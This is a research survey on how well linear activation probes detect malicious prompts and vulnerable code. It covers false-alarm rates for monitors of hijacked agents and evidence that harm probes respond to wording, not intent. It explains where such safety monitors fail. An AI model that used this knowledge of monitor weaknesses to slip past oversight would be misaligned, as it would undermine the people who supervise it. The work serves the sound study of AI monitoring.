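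*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. The kind of harmless cases in the test mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, so the false-positive rate in a calculation like the one above has to be measured on inputs that resemble the monitor's actual traffic.

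False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task several times. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per check becomes 40% over ten checks if the errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). The actual figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how much the errors overlap. A seemingly acceptable rate per message can therefore still produce false alarms in a large share of harmless conversations.

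Some researchers now report results at low false-positive rates. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate alongside AUROC. A figure for one threshold can be noisy, so *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) calculates the area under the curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to the ranges 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%.

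Low rates are also expensive to verify. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. If the true false-positive rate at some lower threshold is α, the chance that none of the m examples exceeds that threshold is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% sure that the chosen threshold keeps the rate at or below α, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which gives

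m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

Gao calculates that this takes 59 examples for a rate of 5%. The same formula gives 299 examples for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. At a rate of 0.01%, roughly half of the alarms in the example above would be genuine. Many published tests use a few hundred harmless prompts, too few to show that a monitor would be usable when one message in 10,000 is malicious.

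## Do directions for malicious requests detect malice or wording?

A probe trained to separate a dataset of malicious requests from a dataset of harmless ones can succeed without detecting what the user wants. Malicious requests often contain alarming words, and each public dataset of them has its own style, so the probe can rely on either.

Researchers use the same few collections again and again, so many of their results depend on how these differ:

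| Collection | Contents |
|---|---|
| AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench | Harmful requests, mostly phrased as instructions |
| BeaverTailsEval, ForbiddenQuestions | Harmful requests, mostly phrased as questions |
| Alpaca, Dolly | Ordinary instructions and questions |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar words |
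| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that sound harmful, and toxic prompts |

### Harm directions that work on other collections

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used only 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 instructions from Alpaca to find a harm direction in each of 12 small language models. The models came from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version that outside developers had edited so that it no longer refuses. On prompts not used for fitting, the best method averaged an AUROC of 0.982. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall averaged 0.797, so it missed about one harmful request in five. A difference of means had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but its recall was only 0.706. These recall figures are rough because the 1% rate depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring of the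 750 harmless test prompts.

The directions also ranked requests from two other harmful collections well. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Harmful requests from | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Surprisingly, XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, were easier to separate from harmful requests than Alpaca's ordinary prompts were. This may be due to phrasing, since the harmful requests in this test and Alpaca's prompts are mostly instructions, while many of XSTest's prompts are questions. A direction that partly detects whether a prompt is phrased as an instruction would give those questions low scores for a reason unrelated to harm.

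Llorente-Saguer ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that the direction detected only that the model was about to refuse, but AUROC in the edited models stayed within 0.003 of its value in the instruction-trained versions. The other was that the direction detected punctuation. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so checking the final punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped final punctuation from all the prompts. Other differences in style and vocabulary remained, and the study did not compare its directions with a classifier that only counts words.

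Harm directions usually still work after the model is trained further. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later models built from each. The average difference between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. Llorente-Saguer found an exception in Gemma-3, where instruction training rotated the harm direction by 73°. On the instruction-trained model, the base model's direction had a recall of 0.175, compared with 0.751 for a direction recomputed on that model.

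Linear probes can also separate safe from unsafe text in many fields and languages when each field or language has its own probe. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) covers eight fields, with 500 training examples per probe, and 16 languages, with 200. On Llama-3.2-3B, logistic regression reached an F1 score of 0.99 for finance and 0.98 for law, but only 0.80 to 0.83 for social media. Even the best models scored in the low to mid 0.70s on a collection of subtle hate speech, which Ermellino and colleagues note rarely contains explicit cues. Probes that rely on wording would produce this pattern, but subtle harm is also harder to recognise by its meaning. The high scores don't show that a probe trained on one field or language works on another, because each probe was trained and tested on the same one.

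Probes for narrower categories of harm have generalized less well. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each for one type of harm, such as employment scams or data theft. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten Alpaca instructions. Average accuracy on held-out data was 0.90. The researchers then tested the probes together on new data, 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school mathematics problems, and counted a prompt as harmful if any probe fired. Accuracy fell to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5, even though mathematics problems look very different from harmful requests.

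It is also doubtful that each of the 55 directions detects the concept it is named for. In nearly every layer the vectors lay close to a single line, so the probes were almost copies of one another. Shah and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring words for "weapon" at one layer and for "data theft" at another, and nine words appeared in both lists, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The shared line may represent harm in general, or anything else that distinguishes the harmful collection from Alpaca.

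### Probes that learned the phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious requests mainly learn surface patterns. They trained probes to separate Alpaca from one of two collections of harmful questions, then tested them on collections not used in training. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of their seven models. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them equals recall.

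| Model | Harmful training examples | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Larger models did not improve recall. Across all seven models, which ranged from 4 to 72 billion parameters, the highest recall on either new collection of harmful requests was 43.4%.

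The probe in the last row fired on 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts but on none of HarmBench's harmful requests, which is hard to explain if it had learned even a rough version of harm. It may have learned to recognise questions instead, because the harmful training examples were questions and the harmless ones were mostly instructions. A harmful instruction would then resemble the harmless examples.

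Training on more varied collections reduces the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, attempts to get around safety training, and instructions hidden in documents. Fomin trained a probe on all but one collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections and 0.912 when they did not. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

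Eleven of Fomin's collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognising the collection. A linear classifier could tell from the activations which of 17 collections a prompt came from, with 89.1% accuracy. Fomin then erased the 16 directions that best identified the collection. This lowered the malice probe's average accuracy on new collections by 1.75 points, while erasing random directions changed almost nothing. If the erased directions had carried only irrelevant style, accuracy should have risen. The effect also varied widely, with a gain of 21.4 points on one collection and a loss of 34.4 on another. Information about style and information about malice seem to share some directions, so a researcher can't simply delete the style and keep the malice. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole drop.

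### Could a word counter do as well?

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with *naive Bayes* classifiers, which see only *n-grams*, meaning single words or short runs of words. Such a classifier counts how often each n-gram g occurs in malicious and in harmless training texts, then adds up the evidence from all the n-grams in a new text x:

log-odds(x) = log [P(malicious) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(g | malicious) / P(g | harmless)]

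An n-gram that is ten times as common in malicious texts as in benign ones adds log 10 to the score, wherever it appears. The classifier has no information about how distant parts of a sentence fit together. On held-out prompts from the training collections, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. The probes' accuracy was above 98%.

This result shows that a detector can classify these collections accurately without recognising malice. It is weaker evidence about what the probes use, because two classifiers can both be right almost every time for different reasons. Testing whether the probes use wording or malice requires examples where the two don't match, such as harmless requests worded like malicious ones.

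Wang and colleagues made such examples by having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replace the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones. The sentence structure and length stayed the same. They trained probes on the original harmful requests and either Alpaca or Dolly, then scored the cleaned versions, on which a good detector should not fire. The probes fired on 63% to 92% of them. In a further experiment, GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned requests without changing their harmless meaning, and most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives false-positive rates for probes trained with Alpaca:

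| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and rephrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The second change preserved the meaning, so the fall in false alarms is good evidence that the probes responded to phrasing. The full stops that Llorente-Saguer found in AdvBench might explain part of this effect, because cleaning preserves a sentence's structure. They can't explain all of it, because Llorente-Saguer found no final punctuation in HarmBench, whose cleaned requests set off nearly as many false alarms.

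However, the cleaned requests are imperfect near misses. GPT-4o was told to use replacements that look or sound like the original words, and one example in its instructions changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A language model might reasonably treat such odd text as a misspelled harmful request. A fairer comparison would also include harmful requests rephrased in the same way. If the probes stopped firing on those too, the new phrasing would be making them miss malice as well as preventing false alarms.

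Wang and colleagues identified two patterns, phrasing and trigger words. The probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest's harmless prompts, which use alarming words for innocent purposes.

Changing the layer or the classifier made little difference. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar collections at the first layer, where the network has done little to combine the words. They caught 23% to 33% of AdvBench requests at that layer and 34% to 43% at the last. Probes on later layers therefore transferred slightly better, but still far worse than the near-perfect scores on familiar collections would suggest.

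The models themselves did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts in four collections. So the information is available to the models, at least once a question has led them to work it out. But these were the original prompts, so the models' answers may also have depended on alarming words.

### Deleting the words that give a prompt away

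*The Illusion of Intent*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a larger failure. When the researchers removed highly predictive words from the prompts, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models. The researchers concluded that the probes are sophisticated keyword counters.

An AUROC below 0.10 means that the scores still separated the two groups strongly, but in the wrong order. Reversing the direction would have given an AUROC above 0.90. If the signal had disappeared, the AUROC would have been about 0.5.

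Deletion might cause this by leaving broken sentences. Suppose that alarming words add 4 to a prompt's score, so malicious prompts score 4, harmless ones score 0, and the AUROC is 1.0. Deleting the alarming words removes those 4 points from the malicious prompts. If the deletion also leaves broken sentences, which score 1 lower than complete ones, the edited prompts score −1. Every harmless prompt then outranks every malicious one, and the AUROC is 0. In this example, the original direction did depend on the deleted words, but the reversal comes from damage to the text.

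A probe can also produce a reversal without any damage. Training may have given negative weight to a feature common in malicious prompts, because the positive weight on alarming words more than outweighed it. When those words are removed, only the feature's negative contribution remains.

Deletion can also change the correct label, because a request without its key noun may no longer be malicious or even meaningful. A good detector should then give it a low score, which the test would wrongly count as a miss. This alone would not explain the reversal, though, because if the edited prompts had become ordinary harmless text, they would score about the same as the other harmless prompts and the AUROC would be near 0.5. The result is strong evidence that the probes relied heavily on the deleted words, but much weaker evidence that the activations contain nothing else about intent.

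### Giving both groups the same words

A cleaner test uses whole sentences, with malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. *The Illusion of Intent* includes a set of such prompts, and standard probes performed poorly on it. In a pilot study, training on pairs of such prompts substantially improved the results.

XSTest has a similar design, and Tsatsos used it to compare probes with classifiers that use only the text. XSTest's prompts fall into types, such as words with two meanings or questions about historical events, and most harmless types have an unsafe counterpart with the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained both on seven groups of types and tested them on the eighth, so a probe could not succeed by learning how one type's words were used. The best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier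 that counted single words scored 0.679, and prompt length alone scored 0.508. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 and beat the best text classifier on every group in all four base models.

This is the best evidence here that a linear probe can detect more than vocabulary, though word order and grammar may still contribute, since the text classifiers captured little of either. It also shows that the false alarms on XSTest in Wang and colleagues' experiment don't mean the activations lack information about harm. Their harmless training examples came from ordinary collections, where an alarming word usually indicated harm. XSTest's harmless prompts also contain alarming words, so a probe has to use something else to distinguish them from harmful prompts.

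The advantage shrank when Tsatsos moved the same probes to OR-Bench:

| Base model | Probe's AUROC on XSTest | Probe's AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

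For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead over the text classifier was only 0.03. At the same default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They responded to something close to harm, but also to prompts that only looked harmful. Some of the errors may be in the labels, which come from OR-Bench's own moderation process and were not independently checked by Tsatsos.

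Training a detector on harmless texts that resemble malicious requests does not always stop it from responding to wording. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* found that detectors for dangerous biology and chemistry requests responded to technical terms in harmless expert discussions. An earlier detector had the same weakness even though its training data included many harmless texts from the field. The paper attributes this partly to how such detectors combine token scores, which lets a few high-scoring words decide the result.

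In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built a much larger matched set of up to a million labelled prompts. They found that the labels in many public safety collections can be predicted from the words alone, and that on some of them a probe gets close to its best AUROC after only 32 labelled examples. For their own set, they took harmful requests from 31 public collections. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite each request in the style of a real user and add a harmless twin that kept as many of the words as possible. They also tracked words that kept appearing only in harmful prompts or only in harmless ones, and had later pairs use those words in the opposite kind of prompt.

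Even with words balanced in this way, probes improved steadily as models grew. Across seven Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the probe's error roughly followed

1 − AUROC = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted to the task. A plain count of words would not change with the size of the model, so larger models must be adding something that a linear readout can use. The probes in this comparison combined all the layers and took the highest smoothed token score, which makes them more elaborate than a single direction at one layer. Their test prompts also came from the same process as their training prompts. With a million examples, a probe could learn some habit in how Claude writes harmless twins, even if no single word gives the answer away.

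### Why the studies disagree

Llorente-Saguer reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues, partly because they tested their detectors on different kinds of prompts. Both trained detectors on AdvBench and Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer tested on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words but are not phrased like AdvBench's requests. Wang and colleagues tested on cleaned requests, which are phrased like AdvBench's but lack the dangerous words. A direction that tracked AdvBench's phrasing could pass the first test and fail the second. Llorente-Saguer did not run the second test, so the high AUROC does not rule out such a direction.

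The source of the harmful examples also matters. When Llorente-Saguer compared XSTest's harmless prompts with harmful requests from other collections, the average AUROC was at least 0.975. Tsatsos compared them with XSTest's own unsafe prompts, which share their style and vocabulary, and none of the base-model probes exceeded 0.931, even though they were trained on XSTest examples. The two studies used different models, but the higher figure is probably due in part to differences between collections.

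Thresholds explain another part of the gap. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the probe's default threshold, so some of the errors may arise because scores shift on a new collection. Tsatsos measured such a shift directly. OR-Bench's toxic prompts scored lower overall than XSTest's unsafe ones, so a threshold that caught 90% of the XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the OR-Bench ones. Thresholds may also explain the conflict over XSTest. Llorente-Saguer set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on a pool of prompts that included XSTest, whereas Wang and colleagues' thresholds came from training. But a shift in scores is a poor explanation for a probe that flags a tenth of Dolly and none of HarmBench, since that probe seems to score many harmless prompts above the harmful ones.

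The results for HarmBench are harder to reconcile. Llorente-Saguer's directions, fitted to 200 examples, had an average AUROC of 0.961 on it. Fomin's probe, trained on tens of thousands of prompts, caught only 42.8% of HarmBench at its default threshold. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a later study of the same model, David and Fomin (2026) measured an AUROC of about 0.81 on HarmBench, so the threshold does not explain the whole difference. Different definitions of malice may also contribute. Llorente-Saguer used HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Fomin used 400 prompts, the size of the full text collection, which also includes requests to reproduce copyrighted works. Fomin's training examples also mixed harmful requests with hidden instructions and attempts to extract passwords, which may have little in common beyond the label "malicious".

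David and Fomin also found that the same type of probe improves when the model is told to classify the input before the probe reads its activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from about 0.81 to 0.91, and the average over nine collections rose by 3.8 points. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models can identify harmful prompts when asked. However, an instruction to sort inputs into "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, still raised the average by 3.6 points. Such instructions evidently make malicious and harmless prompts easier to separate, but David and Fomin do not claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness itself.

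## Do directions for software vulnerability recognise vulnerable code?

Detectors for malicious requests are hard to assess because the malicious and harmless examples usually come from different collections with different wording. Software vulnerabilities allow a better test because a project's history keeps the code from before and after a security fix, and the two versions are often identical except for a few lines. A direction that separates such pairs can't depend on the topic, the programmer's style or most of the vocabulary.

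### Functions before and after a fix

A *vulnerability* is a flaw an attacker could exploit. Suppose a function copies a username, without checking its length, into a space that holds 64 characters. A longer name would overwrite neighbouring memory, so the fix adds a line that rejects names that are too long. Researchers collect such repairs, label the old function "vulnerable" and the new one "secure", and sort the pairs by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. The username function has an out-of-bounds write, CWE-787. Another common type is SQL injection, CWE-89, where a user's text becomes part of a database command.

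The labels are often wrong. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, cite an earlier audit that found that 20% to 71% of labels in datasets of this kind were inaccurate. They also cite a manual inspection in which many functions were vulnerable only because of how other code called them. The username function, for example, is harmless if every caller checks the length first, so a detector that reads only the function cannot determine whether it is vulnerable.

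### Ordering pairs and classifying functions

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of vulnerability directions. It examined eight open language models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, most of them specialised for code. The test data were pairs of C functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, from DeltaSecommits (1,618 pairs), SVEN (423) and PreciseBugs (4,101). At each layer, the researchers subtracted the secure mean from the vulnerable mean and rescaled the result to length 1. They then counted how often the vulnerable version scored higher than its fix, using only pairs that had not been used to compute the direction. On DeltaSecommits this happened in 87–88% of pairs at every layer they tested from the 3rd to the 23rd, and in 70% at the 27th. The other two collections gave similar results. Averaged over the 3rd to 23rd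 layers, the figures for different groups of models ranged only from 83% to 86%.

Melo and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes to label functions one at a time, with no second version for comparison. The best AUROC was 0.648.

These two results are compatible, as a small example shows:

| Pair | Vulnerable version's score | Fixed version's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.0 |
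| C | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in every pair, so the direction orders 100% of pairs correctly. AUROC compares each vulnerable function with all the fixed ones, including those from other pairs. The score of 1.1 is higher than one of the three fixed scores, 3.1 is higher than two and 5.1 is higher than all three, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. No threshold classifies more than four of the six functions correctly. Any threshold low enough to flag the vulnerable function in pair A also flags the fixed functions in B and C.

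The scores in the table depend mostly on which function it is and only slightly on whether it has the flaw. Suppose that both versions of a function share a base score, which varies across functions with standard deviation σ. Each version also has its own random noise with standard deviation τ, and a vulnerability adds δ. If the base scores and the noise follow bell curves, then

share of pairs in the right order = Φ(δ / (√2 τ))

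AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2σ² + 2τ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve is below z. The differences between functions, σ, cancel when a function is compared with its own fix but not when it is compared with other functions. To get 87.5% of pairs right and an AUROC of 0.648, σ has to be about 2.9 times τ. This is only a rough model of the study, because Melo and colleagues measured the ordering with a difference of means and the AUROC with trained probes.

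A monitor that screens new code usually has only one version of each function, so it has to classify that version as vulnerable or safe. Melo and colleagues suggest using the direction in code review instead, where a proposed change comes with the version it replaces. The tool would then only have to report whether the change moves the score towards the safer side.

### Telling one weakness from another

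The same activations contain much clearer information about the type of weakness. Melo and colleagues trained probes on only the vulnerable functions to tell two types apart, such as buffer overflows and path traversal (a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder). The median AUROC across pairs was 0.877. Only closely related types were hard to separate, with some pairs of memory errors scoring between 0.58 and 0.72.

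A probe can do well on this task by recognising what code does, without recognising any flaw. SQL injection occurs in code that builds database queries, and buffer overflows occur in code that writes to memory, but the repaired versions do the same jobs. Melo and colleagues accordingly describe the result as evidence that the models represent what code does. A direction for "SQL injection" trained only against other weaknesses might therefore also fire on safe database code.

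### Length, split pairs and a nonlinear probe

Vulnerable functions in DeltaSecommits are 20% longer on average than secure ones, so a probe might have measured only length. To test this, Melo and colleagues used regression to predict the activations from the length of the code, subtracted the prediction and trained the probes on what remained. The best AUROC for each model was then between 0.641 and 0.657, almost the same as before. Length therefore doesn't explain the probes' modest success on single functions. The test didn't cover pairs, so length might still have helped the direction order them.

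They also kept the vulnerable and fixed versions of each function on the same side of the split between training and test data. Near copies of test examples in the training data usually inflate a detector's score, but here they can lower it, because a probe that has memorised a vulnerable function will tend to classify its nearly identical fix as vulnerable too. Keeping pairs together added 0.016 to the AUROC when the probe read the average over all tokens, and 0.055 when it read only the last token. Using the average instead of the last token made a larger difference, adding 0.117.

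A small nonlinear network with 64 hidden units did no better than the linear probes, with peak AUROCs of 0.635 to 0.644. The probes' linearity is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, although Melo and colleagues leave open whether a larger network or another way of combining tokens would help.

There is some evidence that combining tokens differently helps. A flaw may occupy one line of a long function, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes it. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a detector that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. When they replaced the learned weights with a plain average, accuracy on their validation data fell by 4.2 percentage points.

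### Vulnerable code or code before an edit?

Every vulnerable function in these collections is the version from just before an edit. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may partly track general signs of code before a change. To separate those signs from vulnerability, they would need before-and-after pairs from edits unrelated to security, such as refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. The dataset they found is for the related language C++ and has only 16 examples. If the direction does track those signs, a code-review tool based on it would rate almost any change as an improvement.

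Some of Melo and colleagues' results fit either a signal for vulnerability or a signal for unedited code. The direction was nearly the same from the 3rd layer to the 23rd, with an average cosine of 0.993. A direction computed from one family of weaknesses also ordered 83.9% of pairs from other families correctly on average, though only 70–75% where injection flaws were involved. They take this as a sign that the families share one vulnerability signal. But a signal for unedited code would also transfer between families, and it might appear in early layers, before the network has combined information from much of the function.

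Cichoń and Dmitruk come closest to testing this. They used 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions and trained linear probes on the activations of 67 models. The probes put the vulnerable version above its fix in 76% to 83% of pairs. However, the fixed version was the longer one in 87.5% of pairs, because fixes tend to add code, and a rule that simply called the shorter version vulnerable beat every probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked separately at pairs where this rule would not help. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order, with a classifier that only counts the words and symbols in the code for comparison:

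| Pairs | Probes, range over models | Probes, median | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 564 pairs with lengths within 5% of each other | 0.72–0.83 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 125 pairs in which the fix removed code | 0.41–0.64 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The first row is good evidence that the probes use more than length and vocabulary. The second row suggests that they mostly respond to the kind of code that developers add in a fix, such as a check on input size. A function without such checks is more likely to be vulnerable, but many functions don't need them. A detector of missing checks would therefore order most pairs correctly but still raise false alarms on simple, safe functions.

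The result for removed code is limited by its sample of 125 pairs and by the probes' training data, in which seven out of eight fixes made the function longer. A probe trained on balanced pairs might do better, but Cichoń and Dmitruk did not train one. Their finding may also not apply fully to DeltaSecommits, where the vulnerable functions are longer on average.

### Probes and prompts on Python code

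In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wiryadi (2026) tested linear probes on Python functions. The training data came from SVEN and covered four types of weakness: path traversal, SQL injection, operating-system command injection, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. Wiryadi then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by a change to a single function.

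For comparison, Wiryadi asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable and measured the probability they gave to "yes" rather than "no". The prompts contained no examples, a few worked examples, or an instruction to reason step by step first. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the right order:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
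|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2 | 66.2 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Prompt without examples | 43.8 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 48.6 | 50.3 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 44.5 | 56.5 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 57.8 | 55.5 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 56.2 |

All five probes did statistically significantly better than guessing on types of weakness absent from their training data. Their lead over the models' own step-by-step reasoning was significant only for DeepSeek-Coder, so the evidence that probes do better is weak. The models' written answers were far less useful than their probabilities, because the models gave both versions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs.

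On single SVEN functions with the four familiar types, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85, well above the 0.648 that Melo and colleagues found for C. The four types may be easier because they all involve unsafe handling of outside input, which is often visible in one line. Wiryadi also selected the best way of combining tokens for each model, which was always to take maximum values instead of averages. The test set had only 152 functions. In preliminary runs on weaknesses that mostly occur in C and C++, the probes performed at chance, and Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the type of weakness or the amount of data was responsible.

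Putting examples in the prompt before the function can also improve a probe's accuracy. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), linear probes classified code with 66% to 75% accuracy when the prompt contained only the code, and 69% to 82% when it also included labelled examples of vulnerable and safe code. The examples may give the model something to compare the function with.

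### Flaws with one obvious repair

Directions look much better when secure and insecure code differ in a single choice. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, built 48,000 pairs of programs that differ in one decision about cryptography, such as whether to use the outdated hash function SHA-1 or its stronger successor SHA-256. The pairs cover ten types of mistake in four programming languages. For each of five models, the researchers computed one direction from all ten types. On held-out programs, 89% to 98% of repairs moved the activation towards the secure side.

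They also tested whether the effects of several repairs add up. They wrote a program with ten cryptographic choices and created all 1,024 combinations of secure and insecure options. Adding the effects of individual repairs predicted each combination's score well, with a median R² of 0.968, where 1.0 is a perfect prediction. This matches what the linear representation hypothesis predicts, at least when the rest of the program stays the same.

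The average repair directions for different types nevertheless had a mean cosine of only about 0.1, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for the same type in different programming languages. The shared direction is thus a compromise among ten fairly distinct ones. The held-out programs also contained the same types of repair as the training programs, so part of the direction may track names like "SHA-256". Because each repaired program is compared with the same program without the repair, the 89–98% again measures how often the direction orders a pair correctly.

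In Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) also found a "code security" direction, using artificial pairs of insecure and corrected code. Each prompt contained both versions, labelled (A) and (B), followed by one of the letters as the answer. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for secure and insecure answers separated clearly. Directions from Python, C++ and Java were similar to one another, with cosines between 0.58 and 0.95 across five models. Because the prompts contained both versions, these results are evidence that the model could identify the safer one, but only weak evidence that the direction would recognise a vulnerable function shown alone.

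### How the weakness types differ inside one model

A single direction at one layer may also work better for some weaknesses than for others. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, asked Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to classify 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions. They compared the overall size of the activations at each layer for the functions the model classified correctly. For out-of-bounds writes, the difference between vulnerable and safe code was greatest at layer 2, at 1.99 standard deviations, and soon faded. For double frees, where a program frees the same memory twice, a large difference reappeared at layer 14, at 1.10 standard deviations.

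This makes sense, because recognising a double free requires tracking which memory the program has already freed, while an unsafe write may be visible in one line. But the size of an activation is different from its score along a direction. The difference may also reflect the answer the model was about to give, because the comparison uses only correctly classified functions.

Al Atiiq and colleagues also report that concurrency flaws, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, activated 70% more of the network than memory errors did. That figure is based on nine concurrency cases. The counts of active values reach about 220,000 per layer in a model with 2,304 numbers per token, so they are probably summed over tokens and grow with the length of the function. The researchers report no control for length.

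They also examined attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens the model draws on. The five heads that differed most between the two groups all focused more sharply on safe functions. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the model mainly detects protective code, such as boundary checks, and classifies a function as vulnerable when it finds none. This would fit the probes' dependence on added code in Cichoń and Dmitruk's experiment. Another result fits their conclusion less well. When they replaced the output of layer 11 with its average, the model recognised only 6% of the vulnerable functions it had classified correctly before, but 65% of the safe ones. If missing evidence of safety led to the answer "vulnerable", disabling a layer should have produced more such answers.

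### What models find when they can investigate

A language model may know about vulnerabilities even if its direction for them is weak. Melo and colleagues note that advanced models have found previously unknown flaws in real systems. According to Lbath and Amini, AI agents find flaws much as a security expert would, by running analysis tools, exploring the surrounding code and testing hypotheses. A probe uses the activations from a single pass over a function, before the model has done any of this work. The models that Melo and colleagues studied were also far smaller than the leading ones, and the team did not test whether larger models represent vulnerability differently.

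Reasoning about an isolated function is often not enough either. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, up to 32,768 tokens to reason and answer, but no tools or surrounding code. Across six collections, the models labelled both versions of a function correctly in only 6% to 25% of pairs. On the largest collection, GPT-5.2 called both versions vulnerable 82% of the time. So part of the difficulty is in the task itself. Some functions are mislabelled, and others can't be judged without seeing the code that calls them.

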